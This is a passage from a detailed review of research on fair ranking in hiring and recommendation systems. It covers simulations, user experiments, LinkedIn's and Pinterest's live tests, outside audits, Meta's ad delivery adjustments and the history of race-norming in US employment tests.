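Akpinar and colleagues also analyse a simpler model that can be solved exactly. One newcomer joins at each step, and the site recommends existing members, favouring those with more connections, until the newcomer connects with one. Suppose 35% of newcomers belong to the minority, and newcomers accept a recommended member of their own group with probability 0.7 and a member of the other group with probability 0.3. If both groups had the same average number of connections per member, the minority would have 35% of all connections. The model's formulas give them a long-run share of 32.2% with no rule and 33.3% with equal exposure.

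Equal exposure therefore removes about 40% of the shortfall. The majority no longer gets extra recommendations because of its larger networks, but newcomers still prefer their own group, and most newcomers belong to the majority. Unlike in the larger simulation, the gap settles at a fixed level. To close it, the site would have to keep adjusting its recommendations as the network changed, so that 35% of newcomers connected with a minority member.

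The direction of the gap also depends on the model. If newcomers in both groups preferred the other group equally strongly, the minority would end up with larger networks on average. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) simulates five recommendation algorithms and finds that three tended to reduce the minority's visibility when both groups initially preferred the other. But it measures visibility by who appears in the top 10% of members, and a group's average network size can rise while its share of the top 10% falls.

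De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, argue more generally that a rule applied at each step may fail because the underlying feedback continues. In one example, a platform starts with 495 users in one group and 505 in another. In each round, members of the first group have a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation, and members of the second a 50% chance. Users who receive none leave, and their replacements tend to come from whichever group is then larger. The first group eventually shrinks to a small minority.

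A fixed rule would work better in this example. If both groups had the same chance of a recommendation, they would leave at the same rate, and replacements would on average preserve the existing balance. The rule would remove the only difference that makes the groups diverge, whereas in the connection network it did not change the difference in viewing.

Akpinar and colleagues cite a simulation of music recommendation by Ferraro, Serra and Bauer in which repeated re-ranking to reduce gender imbalance led the underlying recommender to produce fairer lists by itself over time.

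## Experiments with people choosing from ranked lists

Simulations require an assumption about how people respond to a re-ranked list. Researchers can measure that response in experiments by randomly assigning people to see the same candidates in different orders, then comparing whom they choose.

### Three orders of the same ten workers

For *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) recruited 1,079 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks, to act as employers. Each participant filled three jobs: shopping for someone, staffing an event and helping with a house move. For each job, they saw ten workers on one page and picked four in order of preference.

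The workers came from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The researchers selected three real search results, each with seven men and three women, with most of the women in the bottom half. Participants saw each worker's completed tasks, positive reviews and reliability, with new names in place of the real ones. Every participant saw all three sets, each randomly paired with one of the jobs. The workers were ordered by TaskRabbit's own ranking, at random, or by LinkedIn's DetGreedy with a target of 42% women, their share of workers on the site.

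The DetGreedy lists had women at positions 2, 4 and 6. This is a bigger change than the target calls for, since rounding 42% down requires women only by positions 3, 5 and 8. The table gives women's share of the choices under each order:

| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit | Random | DetGreedy | All four choices: TaskRabbit | Random | DetGreedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
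| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

For moving jobs, DetGreedy nearly tripled women's share of first choices but raised their share of all four choices by only about five percentage points. Sühr and colleagues conclude that it mainly moved women up participants' preference lists and had less effect on how many women they picked. Re-ranking would therefore affect women's share more when an employer hires one person than when it invites four to interview.

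Random order alone produced about two thirds of the gain in first choices for moving jobs and about three quarters of the gain in all four choices, so most of the benefit came from removing TaskRabbit's order, which had placed women low.

Choices also changed less than exposure did. Under the logarithmic curve, DetGreedy raised women's average share of exposure from 21% to 31%. Women's share of all four choices, averaged over the three jobs, rose from 27% to 31%. Participants could see all ten workers without scrolling, and even with TaskRabbit's order they picked women more often than the curve predicts.

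### Experience, stereotypes and personal ideas of fairness

The effect differed between the three sets of workers. These figures are averages over the three jobs, with TaskRabbit's order first and DetGreedy's second:

| Set | Tasks completed by men | Tasks completed by women | Women's share of first choices | Women's share of all four choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 to 634 | 7 to 141 | 5% → 14% | 18% → 22% |
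| 2 | 0 to 6 | 2 to 10 | 36% → 56% | 46% → 47% |
| 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 5% → 14% | 18% → 24% |

Sühr and colleagues attribute the differences to the workers' records. In set 1, participants could see that most of the men had far more experience, which weakened the effect of a better position. In set 3, men and women had similar records, so position mattered more. In set 2, the women's records were at least as good as the men's, and participants already gave them nearly half of the places, so moving the women up could add little.

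The explanation for set 2 applies only to the total number of women chosen, because women's share of first choices rose by about 19 points. Women also filled nearly half of the places while making up 30% of the list, so each woman was about twice as likely to be chosen as each man.

The difference between sets 1 and 3 is weaker evidence because the women in set 3 started in the last three positions, so DetGreedy moved them further. It raised their share of exposure by 11 percentage points, compared with 8 in set 1. For each extra point of exposure, women's share of all choices rose by about 0.6 points in set 3 and 0.5 in set 1, so the different starting positions could account for most of the difference between the two sets.

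To test for job stereotypes, the researchers swapped the workers' genders and kept everything else the same, so that each list had seven women and three men. For moving jobs with set 1, DetGreedy raised the three men's share of choices from 15.3% to 23.3%, but raised the share of three women with identical records only from 16.5% to 18.4%. Stereotypes did not always favour men. Across all the sets, men in the minority received a smaller share of choices under DetGreedy than women in the minority for event staffing (27.6% against 32.4%) and for shopping (28.7% against 32.9%).

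This suggests that employers who associate a job with men respond less when a ranker moves women up. Overall, however, the study found no statistically significant difference in DetGreedy's effect between minority men and minority women, so the result for one set and one job is only suggestive.

Some participants had their own ideas of fairness. In a sample of 100 of the longer written explanations, about 12% described deliberately balancing men and women, while 35% preferred to treat similar workers alike regardless of gender. Some picked people from the bottom of the list to give beginners a chance. Others favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in another, so comparisons between jobs are not entirely independent. A participant who wants two women among four choices will pick two however the list is ordered, which may help explain why DetGreedy affected first choices more than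 the total number of women chosen.

### Changing the number of women on the list

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, varied the number of women on a list and randomised the order. For each of 14 professions, they wrote eight biographies with similar qualifications and assigned male or female names and pronouns at random. Participants on Mechanical Turk picked their top four of the eight to recommend to a friend. For each profession, 100 people saw a list with two women, 100 saw one with four and 100 saw one with six.

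If gender has no influence, women's share of the recommendations should on average match their share of the list. With four women and four men, the choices were consistent with this in ten professions, including some with very few women in real life:

| Profession | Women in the US profession | Women among the four chosen | Women among first choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 3.5% | 50% | 46% |
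| Orthopaedic surgeon | 5.3% | 47% | 54% |
| Software engineer | 19.3% | 53% | 47% |
| Dermatologist | 48.9% | 45% | 45% |
| Obstetrician-gynaecologist | 57.0% | 60% | 59% |
| Nanny | 94.0% | 58% | 53% |

The clear exceptions were obstetrician-gynaecologists and nannies. Sixteen of 100 participants recommended four female obstetrician-gynaecologists and no men, whereas chance would produce one or two such answers. Female participants accounted for most of the preference in both professions, and changing the mix did not remove it. The results for dermatologists and urologists also differed from chance, but less strongly, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for testing 14 professions.

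For seven professions, including plumbers and software engineers, the researchers found no bias at any of the three mixes, so participants recommended women in proportion to their share of the list. A service can raise that share only if it has enough qualified women to show, which is unlikely for plumbers. With 100 participants per list, the experiment could have missed a preference of three or four percentage points.

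Peng and colleagues report that participants rarely showed bias in their first choice and suggest that bias emerged as the task became harder. But one choice per person provides much less data than four. Participants preferred female obstetrician-gynaecologists in 59% of first choices and 60% of all four, yet only the 60% figure was statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that first choices are less biased.

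### Mirror-image rankings with unequal results

*Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (2025), by Fabris, Rus and colleagues, directly tested whether candidates who get more exposure in a ranking are shortlisted more often. The experiment was part of FINDHR, an EU-funded project on fairness in algorithmic hiring. In it, 142 online participants in Europe shortlisted candidates for ten jobs. Each participant saw lists of either 10 or 20 people and picked either one or three of them.

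Half the candidates had European names and half had names from countries such as Nigeria, Pakistan and Turkey. The researchers gave both groups equivalent qualifications and ranked the candidates in three ways. The first ranking followed fitness scores from independent raters, who had not seen the candidates' names, employers or universities. The second filled each place with the best remaining European candidate with 80% probability, and otherwise with the best remaining non-European candidate. The third reversed those probabilities.

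The table shows how much less likely non-European candidates were to be shortlisted than European ones:

| Order | All conditions | Strong position bias | Weak position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring Europeans | 22% | 41% | 4% |
| By fitness | 12% | 19% | – |
| Favouring non-Europeans | 1% | 2% | 0% |

The second and third orders gave opposite groups equally large advantages in exposure. If participants had otherwise viewed the groups equally, the two orders should also have produced equal and opposite advantages in shortlisting. But the order favouring Europeans gave them a large advantage, while the one favouring non-Europeans only brought the groups level. Ordering by fitness gave the groups nearly equal exposure but left a 12% gap in shortlisting. Non-Europeans therefore needed much more exposure than Europeans to be shortlisted equally.

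Fabris and colleagues suggest that people pay less attention to candidates from whom they expect less, so the disadvantages of a low position and of seeming foreign add up. A non-European name alone had no visible effect. Participants shortlisted 18% of non-European candidates who had worked and studied in Europe, compared with 17% of Europeans. They shortlisted only 12% of recent migrants, who had foreign employers and universities and described their experience in less usual terms. The independent raters also scored these migrants slightly lower, at 3.04 out of 5 against 3.28, apparently because of the wording. Part of the gap may therefore come from the profiles' wording rather than from a reaction to the candidates' origin.

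The split between strong and weak position bias is less reliable than the overall result. The researchers made this split afterwards, based on how high the chosen candidates had been on the list, and their description appears to reverse the two labels. Choosing from the top of the list can also reflect merit, because all three orders put the fitter members of each group first. Participants took 31% of their shortlist from the bottom half when candidates were similar, but only 18% when candidates' fitness varied widely.

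Showing full profiles instead of making participants click for details raised the share chosen from the bottom half of the list from 22% to 27%. An employer could therefore slightly reduce the importance of position by showing full profiles, without changing the order. Telling participants that an AI had selected the candidates made no significant difference.

The researchers also interviewed 12 people with hiring experience. Four described a preference that re-ranking does not remove. They said they would look for candidates already living where the company was, partly because relocation can be costly and risky.

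### Balanced shortlists without biased managers

Women can make up a smaller share of hires than of a gender-balanced shortlist, even if the hiring manager treats everyone alike. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) attribute this to overlap between the ranker's criteria and the manager's.

Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply, the two groups are equally qualified overall, and the ranker shortlists the ten highest-scoring applicants from each. The shortlisted men are the top seventh of their group and the women are the top third of theirs, so the men have higher scores on average. A manager who judges by the same criteria as the ranker will then prefer more of the men. If the manager's criteria are unrelated to the ranker's, the shortlisted men and women will be equally strong on average by the manager's standards, and half of those hired will be women.

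Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated the overlap from about 800,000 applications to eight US technology companies. They trained one model to predict which applicants passed the first screening and another to predict which of those got past the first interview. The two models' scores had an average correlation of 0.43, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. They then simulated equal shortlists for jobs where women were in the minority. Women made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of those who passed the interview. For engineering and technical jobs, women made up 36% of those who passed the interview.

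They propose narrowing that gap by having the ranker select for qualities the manager is likely to overlook. Ranking by the manager's past choices would widen the gap.

The simulation used no real decisions about balanced shortlists. Both models used only CVs and job details, whereas a manager also learns from the interview. If the interview makes the manager's choices more independent of the ranker's scores, more women would be selected than the simulation predicts.

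The same thing may have happened in the TaskRabbit experiment. Participants could see the experience and reviews of the workers DetGreedy had moved up, so they could partly reverse the change by choosing workers based on that information.

### From crowd workers to professionals

The main strength of these experiments is random assignment. When participants see the same workers in different orders, any systematic difference in their choices must come from the order. But most of these participants had no job to fill and nothing to lose from a poor choice. Sühr and colleagues offered a $0.15 bonus if the company hired someone the participant recommended, but paid it to everyone.

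Experiments with ten people on one page may also underestimate the effect of re-ranking, because in a long list re-ranking can affect whether a recruiter sees someone at all. Professional recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, view an average of 106 CVs per job. Since nobody in these experiments did the job, the experiments cannot show whether re-ranking led to better or worse hires.

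An experiment with professionals addressed some of these weaknesses, though it used pairs of candidates instead of lists. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the choices of 1,411 people working in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The candidates were 528 people who had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could return borrowed money. The professionals chose one candidate from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen candidates had performed.

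Some professionals decided without AI, while others saw grades from one of two AIs. One was trained without gender or nationality, and the other used both and favoured men and Germans. Without AI, the professionals tended to choose women and Germans. Grades from the AI trained without gender or nationality removed the preference for women, while grades from the other AI turned it into a preference for men. Neither AI removed the preference for Germans.

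The professionals followed both AIs only loosely. Even when one candidate's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following either AI. Their stated preferences for certain kinds of candidate influenced their choices as much with the AI as without it. As in the experiments on lists, Gaudeul and colleagues found that a fairer recommendation changes some choices but leaves the chooser's preferences in place. Performance in a five-minute arithmetic task is also a very limited measure of how well someone would do a real job.

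Recruiters can also correct an imbalance in what a ranker shows them. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 real jobs handled by Jobindex recruiters between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, an AI recommended 100 candidates, whom the recruiter could check or ignore before searching the CV database. The search results hid names, photos and gender. The researchers divided women's chance of reaching each stage by men's, so a ratio of 1 means parity. When recruiters checked the recommendations, the ratios were:

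| Stage | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Among the 100 recommended | 0.66 |
| Viewed, from recommendations or searches | 0.73 |
| Clicked | 0.78 |
| Contacted | 0.85 |

The gap narrowed at every stage, so these recruiters contacted a more balanced group than the AI recommended. Women still did worse than men overall, but the ratios count everyone in the database, whether or not they suited the job. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer scrutiny leads to fairer choices. Hiding names and photos may also have helped, since participants in the crowd experiments saw cues they could use to favour one group.

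Recruiters who ignored the recommendations contacted a slightly less balanced group, with a ratio of 0.81. This does not establish that seeing the recommendations made recruiters fairer, because recruiters chose when to use them, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The two sets of jobs may therefore have differed from the start.

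## Live tests by companies and outside audits

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns customers to two versions of its product and compares what they do during normal use. These tests can involve far more people than a laboratory study, but the company decides what to measure and what to publish. Outside auditors can check the results, although they see much less of the system than the company does.

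### LinkedIn's test of DetGreedy

In 2018, LinkedIn tested DetGreedy for three weeks in Talent Search, the tool recruiters use to find candidates. Geyik and colleagues report that the test covered hundreds of thousands of recruiters. A random half saw re-ranked lists, and the rest saw the usual lists, ranked by a model trained to predict successful hires. For each search, the re-ranking target was the gender mix of all candidates who met the recruiter's criteria.

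| Measure | Usual ranking | DetGreedy |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates | – | Within 1% of usual |
| Messages accepted by candidates | – | Within 1% of usual |

A search had representative results if its list met the rounded-down minimum for each gender at every position. A MinSkew of −0.259 means the worse-off gender had about 77% of its target share, and −0.011 means about 99%. The changes in messages were not statistically significant. LinkedIn extended the re-ranking to all Recruiter users worldwide.

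The fairness results mainly confirm that the software worked. With two groups, DetGreedy meets the minimums unless it runs out of candidates from one group, so the share of representative searches was bound to rise sharply. Recruiters' response was much harder to predict, and a test of this size would probably have detected a large fall in messages.

Messages are a crude measure of accuracy, however. A recruiter who wants to contact ten people may send ten messages whatever the order of the list. Candidates accept messages when they want to talk, whether or not they would do the job well. The published results also do not break down messages by the candidate's gender or include interviews and hires. The test is good evidence that LinkedIn could balance its lists without discouraging recruiters, but it does not show whether more women were contacted or hired.

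The target also depends on the recruiter's filters. Suppose women are 40% of the people who could do a job, but only 25% of those with ten years of unbroken experience. If the recruiter filters for that experience, DetGreedy's target for women is 25%, and a list that meets it counts as representative.

LinkedIn put the re-ranking at the end of the process because other rules applied after the model scores candidates could upset a balance set earlier. One such rule removes people who already work for the recruiter's company. Geyik and colleagues describe the re-ranker as a fail-safe that can work alongside efforts to reduce bias in the training data or the model.

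### A live test that counted outcomes by group

LinkedIn tested score adjustment and measured outcomes for each group, with members grouped by how often they use the site rather than by demographics. Nandy and colleagues applied their two methods to the feature that suggests people to connect with. Members who rarely use the site receive few invitations, so a model trained on past invitations tends to rank them low, and they continue to receive few.

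The researchers learned the adjustments from two weeks of data and applied them to the top 100 candidates for each user. They set the blending weight α to 0.99, which is almost the full adjustment. Invitations to infrequent members changed as follows:

| Method | Invitations sent | Invitations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile mapping (equal opportunity) | +5.72% | +4.85% |
| Random moves between score intervals (equalized odds) | +2.77% | +2.26% |

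The results for frequent members did not change significantly. Nandy and colleagues conclude that the adjustments improved the recommendations overall. This is plausible because the gain came from real users, not from scores the method had altered. Equalized odds, the stricter goal, produced about half the gain.

A small loss for frequent members could still have gone unnoticed. If infrequent members received a tenth of all invitations, a 5.72% gain for them would correspond to a loss of only about 0.6% for everyone else. Acceptances rose slightly less than invitations, so the acceptance rate among infrequent members fell by just under 1% with quantile mapping.

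The result may not carry over to hiring, because a recruiter with one vacancy has to choose between candidates, whereas a user who likes an extra suggestion can send another invitation.

### An outside audit of Talent Search

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) examined LinkedIn's candidate rankings without the company's permission or knowledge. They collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches between December 2024 and May 2025, and repeated many of the searches on several days.

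Forty of the searches used only a job title and the New York City area, and the researchers recorded the first 200 results. The other 38 were detailed searches based on real job advertisements. An AI model turned each advertisement into search terms, which the researchers refined until fewer than about 1,000 candidates matched, so they could see the whole list.

The auditors used Recruiter Lite, which costs $170 a month, rather than the full version of LinkedIn's recruiting software, which is sold to established companies for many thousands of dollars a year. Recruiter Lite hides the details of anyone more than three connections away from the user, so the auditors left these people out of the analysis. They inferred gender from first names, mainly using US Social Security records, and the results matched hand labelling in 95% of 5,700 cases.

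In nearly every detailed search they analysed, women's share of the first 25 places was below their share of the whole list. Most of the gap had disappeared by positions 75 to 100. The audit's average MinSkew is much worse than the figure LinkedIn published after introducing DetGreedy:

| List | Average MinSkew | Equivalent share of target |
|---|---|---|
| Audit, top 25 | −0.360 | 70% |
| Audit, top 50 | −0.278 | 76% |
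| Audit, top 75 | −0.247 | 78% |
| Audit, top 100 | −0.213 | 81% |
| LinkedIn 2018, usual ranking, top 100 | −0.259 | 77% |
| LinkedIn 2018, DetGreedy, top 100 | −0.011 | 99% |

The averages come from 72 searches, and each differs from −0.011 by far more than variation between days and searches would explain. In the top 100, the audit's figure is closer to the result LinkedIn reported without DetGreedy than to the one it reported with DetGreedy.

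The direction of the gap varied by occupation. Women were under-represented near the top of searches for software developers, civil engineers and construction managers, and men near the top of searches for human resources managers and interior designers. Averaging each group's results over all searches partly cancels out these opposite gaps, so a platform can look balanced overall even when its lists for particular jobs are unbalanced.

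The audit found no consistent pattern by race. The race labels were also much less reliable, matching the researchers' own judgement only 72% of the time even with only two categories, non-Hispanic white and everyone else.

### Why some early gaps are unavoidable

Part of any gap near the top comes from rounding. Women can make up only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the first three places, so a target of 30% is impossible to meet exactly. Behzad and colleagues correct for this by calculating the skew closest to zero that is possible at each position and reducing the size of the observed skew by that amount. For example, if the first 25 places include five women and the target is 30%, or 7.5 women, the observed skew is ln(5/7.5), or −0.405. The skew closest to zero would be 0.065, with eight women, so the corrected skew is −0.340. In the audit, women's skew at the top remained clearly negative after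 this correction.

MinSkew also falls below zero by chance, because it always measures the skew of whichever gender is worse off. If women make up 30% of a large pool, a random order has an average MinSkew of about −0.22 in the top 25 and −0.1 in the top 100. The audit's figures are lower than these averages, but comparing them with −0.011 instead of a random order makes the gap look larger.

Errors in the target have a similar effect. In the 40 general searches, the auditors could not see everyone who matched, so they estimated the target from the top 200 results or from national employment statistics. If women are 30% of the pool but the estimate is 35%, a list that matches the pool exactly has a MinSkew of −0.15. If the estimate is 25%, the same list has a MinSkew of −0.07 because men appear under-represented.

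Behzad and colleagues also shuffled the candidates to see what a random order would look like. The table gives each gender's average shortfall in the top 25, in percentage points below its target:

| Lists | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| General searches | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Detailed searches | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Random order | 2.7 | 3.1 |

Women and men can both be underrepresented at once, probably because people without a gender label take some of the places. Compared with a random order, women lost about two percentage points and men gained about two, a difference of about half a person each in a list of 25. The average disadvantage for women is modest, but it matters more if it falls in the first few places, where the auditors saw the largest deviations.

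### How long candidates stay on the list

Recruiters often repeat a search over several days, so a candidate who stays near the top has more chances to be noticed. Behzad and colleagues measured the share of each gender in the top 25 that had left it by a later day:

| Time between lists | General searches: women, men | Detailed searches: women, men |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 39%, 34% | 45%, 38% |
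| Four days | 81%, 73% | 71%, 66% |

In a statistical model that accounted for time, women left the top 25 at a rate 7 percentage points higher than men and the top 50 at a rate 4 points higher. The difference disappeared in the top 75 and top 100. The auditors could not tell whether people had left because they found jobs or because LinkedIn had reordered the list.

The model did not include each person's starting position in the top 25. Someone in 24th place is more likely to drop out than someone in second, so if women tended to start lower, the same gap in position may partly explain the difference in turnover. Turnover is also not always a loss for the group. If one woman replaces another, women's total exposure stays the same and more women receive some of it, much as in a randomised ranking.

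### Whether the two results conflict

LinkedIn's test and the audit could both be correct, because they took place almost seven years apart and used different data. LinkedIn had its own gender labels and could see every candidate, while the auditors relied on first names and an incomplete view. It is harder to tell whether the lists in the audit look like the output of DetGreedy.

The average gap is consistent with how DetGreedy works. DetGreedy rounds each group's minimum down, so when men have higher scores, it includes only the minimum number of women. With a target of 30%, it can wait until positions 4, 7 and 10 to place the first three women. The number of women is then about 0.5 below target on average, which is close to the gap the audit found in the top 25 relative to a random order. The gap also shrinks as a percentage further down the list.

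The variation between searches is less consistent with DetGreedy. DetGreedy keeps each group within one person of its target, or 4 percentage points in a list of 25. In the detailed searches, women's shortfall in the top 25 had a standard deviation of 9 points, about the same as in a random order. Wrong labels and hidden candidates could each add a typical error of about one person, but together they would probably produce only about 6 points of variation. The simplest explanation is that LinkedIn was not applying DetGreedy to these lists, or was using quite different labels or targets.

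Behzad and colleagues, by contrast, think LinkedIn probably does adjust for gender, because the disparities are smaller further down the rankings. But in any ranking, a group's share of the list moves towards its share of the pool as the list gets longer, since the complete list is the pool. Their own random lists also became more balanced with length, so this pattern is weak evidence of an adjustment.

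LinkedIn may have changed its approach. Behzad and colleagues note that they based their description of Talent Search on publications that are several years old. In more recent publications, LinkedIn emphasises methods that avoid demographic data where possible, and prompts that appear when a group is under-represented in a recruiter's results. The auditors never saw such a prompt. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), LinkedIn wrote that it would explore audits by vetted external experts.

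Better access to LinkedIn's systems and data would resolve much of this uncertainty. The auditors tried to create artificial profiles for controlled tests, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks interfered. They ask the company for test accounts that real recruiters would never see, documentation of the current re-ranking and privacy-protected demographic data. The 2018 test is evidence of what DetGreedy achieved when LinkedIn introduced it, but it doesn't show how balanced the company's lists are today.

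### How much of the list people read

Even with perfect labels, an auditor's verdict can depend on the assumed attention curve, as it did for the dating-service lists. Suppose the six applicants are ranked ABBBAA, where A is a man and B a woman. If each position gets half as much attention as the one above, the men receive 56% of the total. If each gets 90% as much as the one above, the men receive 48%. The two groups receive equal attention at about 62%.

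Because the right attention curve is uncertain, Sapiezynski and colleagues test whether at least one geometric curve gives a group a share of attention close enough to its share of the list. ABBBAA passes because such a curve exists. AAABBB gives the men more attention under every declining curve, so it can pass only if the curve is nearly flat.

The test was applied to data that other researchers had collected from a résumé search engine, covering 35 job titles in 20 US cities. The analysis used the 412 lists with at least 100 candidates. Gender was estimated from first names, and people with ambiguous names were counted as partly male and partly female.

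A list passed if the difference between a gender's share of attention and its share of the list was less than one standard error. In a list of 100 with 30% women, for example, women had to receive between about 25% and 35% of the attention. 92% of the lists passed with at least one curve. About 6% appeared biased against women with every curve, and 3% against men. With a limit of two standard errors, every list passed.

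Passing the test is weak evidence of fairness, because the attention curve that makes a list look fair may differ greatly from how recruiters read it. When Sapiezynski and colleagues assumed that recruiters view between 10% and 50% of the results on average, more lists under-represented women than under-represented men at every value they tried. They describe the work as a demonstration of the test, not an audit, because they did not know how recruiters used the site.

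The same uncertainty affects the LinkedIn audit. Talent Search shows 25 candidates per page, and the gender gap was largest on the first page. The gap matters a great deal if recruiters stop there, but much less if they view about four pages, which is roughly how many candidates the Jobindex recruiters viewed. Outside auditors have to assume how far recruiters read, though LinkedIn could measure it.

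### Skin tone in Pinterest's results

Pinterest, a site for finding and saving images, has published a longer series of live tests than LinkedIn. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company changed its fashion and beauty results to show a wider range of skin tones. Pinterest groups images by the skin tones visible in them and does not try to infer its users' ethnicity.

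Its first method, called round-robin, sorts the images into one queue for each range of skin tones and takes the best remaining image from each queue in turn. Images with no visible skin or with scores below a threshold keep their original positions. Round-robin spreads skin tones evenly near the top, but it doesn't account for how much relevance is lost with each swap.

Pinterest later replaced it with a determinantal point process, or DPP, which weighs relevance against similarity. It looks for the set of images Y that maximises

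2θ × (sum of relevance scores in Y) + log det(S)

where S is a table of how similar each pair of images in Y is, here in skin tone. The determinant, det(S), is close to 1 when the images are all different and close to 0 when any two are nearly alike. A higher θ gives more weight to relevance. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so the system adds one image at a time, choosing whichever raises the total most.

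Suppose the first image has been chosen and there are two candidates for second place, one with a similarity of 0.9 to the first image and the other with a similarity of 0.1. With two images, the determinant is 1 minus the squared similarity, so the diversity terms are −1.66 and −0.01. If θ is 5, the more similar image needs a relevance score about 0.17 higher to be placed second.

Pinterest measured diversity as the share of searches with every skin-tone range present in the top ten images that show skin. The tests lasted at least three weeks, with a few million users in each group for the search and product pages and hundreds of thousands for the new-user feed. The main results were:

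| Page and date | Change | Diversity | User engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, October 2020 | Added round-robin | +250% | Rose |
| Search, April 2021 | Replaced round-robin with DPP | Little change | Rose |
| Related products, September–November 2020 | Added round-robin | +270% | Neutral |
| Related products, March–April 2022 | Replaced round-robin with DPP | Fell slightly | Clicks and saves rose by over 5% |
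| New-user feed, September 2021 | Added round-robin | +650% | Neutral |

Silva and colleagues conclude that the original rankings did not make the best possible trade-off, since diversity could rise without reducing engagement. In the related-products tests, round-robin had no measurable effect on engagement compared with the old ranking, but replacing it with DPP raised clicks and saves by more than 5% and the share of users making a purchase by 1.3%. So even though the comparison with the old ranking found no loss of engagement, round-robin's strict rotation had been giving up some relevance that a more flexible method could keep.

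The large percentages partly reflect low starting points. Diversity on this measure cannot exceed 100%, so it can rise by 250% only if fewer than 29% of searches met the standard before, and by 650% only if fewer than 14% did. The paper does not give the actual levels. The measure is also easy to satisfy, because a top ten with seven images in one range and one in each of three others counts as fully diverse.

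Pinterest also changed the first stage of its system, which selects the candidates for ranking, to give the re-ranker a wider variety of skin tones. One method fetches extra candidates until each skin-tone range has enough. Another keeps a separate list of the best matches in each range so that the system does not discard them early.

Fetching extra candidates raised diversity in the new-user feed by 63%. In search, requiring a minimum share of certain candidates added 14% to what DPP had achieved. On the related-products page, separate lists increased diversity by 8% among the candidates but by only about 1% in the final results, because the ranking stage made little use of the added variety.

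Pinterest had adopted DPP for all users of the related-products page by 2023, and the published tests end in March of that year. The tests are strong evidence that a large service can diversify its results without driving users away, but they do not measure which creators or sellers gained exposure. A user looking for clothes also may not mind who models them, while an employer who prefers one group might respond differently to a re-ranked list of people.

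### Meta's adjustment of ad delivery

Advertising platforms also decide who sees an opportunity, but they rank ads for each user instead of ranking people for a recruiter. As Behzad and colleagues recount, outside researchers found that Facebook delivered identical job ads disproportionately to certain groups, even when advertisers had not targeted those groups.

In 2022, Meta settled a US Department of Justice case accusing it of discrimination in the delivery of housing ads. The settlement led to the Variance Reduction System, which Meta introduced for US housing ads in January 2023. Once enough people have seen an ad, the system compares their mix of sexes and estimated races with that of everyone eligible to see it. It then adjusts the ad's bids in later auctions to bring the two closer together. Meta estimates race with a version of BISG, the method based on surnames and addresses. The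 system uses group totals rather than individual labels.

The settlement required that by the end of 2023, the two audiences differ by at most 10% for 91.7% of housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race. These targets concern who sees an ad, not who rents or buys a home.

A platform can meet such targets by showing an ad to fewer people in the favoured group, without showing it to more people in the other. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system with real ads in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They found that it reduced the differences between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person. Advertisers therefore got less exposure for the same budget, and some users lost the chance to see the ads. The settlement was due to expire in June 2026, after which Meta could decide whether to keep the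 system.

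## Group-adjusted scores in US employment testing, and the law

Reordering candidates according to their group can be illegal, even if it barely reduces accuracy. The closest precedent is a US government programme of the 1980s that ranked job seekers by their percentile within their own racial group, much as quantile mapping does in modern rankers. Congress banned the practice in 1991, but the ban applies to "employment related tests", and it is unclear whether a ranker counts as one.

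### Percentiles within racial groups

The General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) measured cognitive, perceptual and manual skills. State employment offices, with help from the Department of Labor's US Employment Service, used it to choose which job seekers to refer to employers. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test* that about 30 state agencies gave the test to some 600,000 applicants a year.

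Gottfredson's 1994 critique, *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, reports that Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. These gaps created a legal risk for employers. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court had ruled that a test that disproportionately excludes a racial group is unlawful unless it relates to the job, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability.

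To keep employers from avoiding the test, the Employment Service gave state offices a new scoring method in 1981:

1. The office turned each applicant's results into five scores, one for each broad family of jobs.
2. It converted each score to a percentile among earlier test-takers of the same group: Black, Hispanic or "other", which mostly meant white and Asian.
3. It referred applicants in order of percentile, without telling the employer which group they belonged to.

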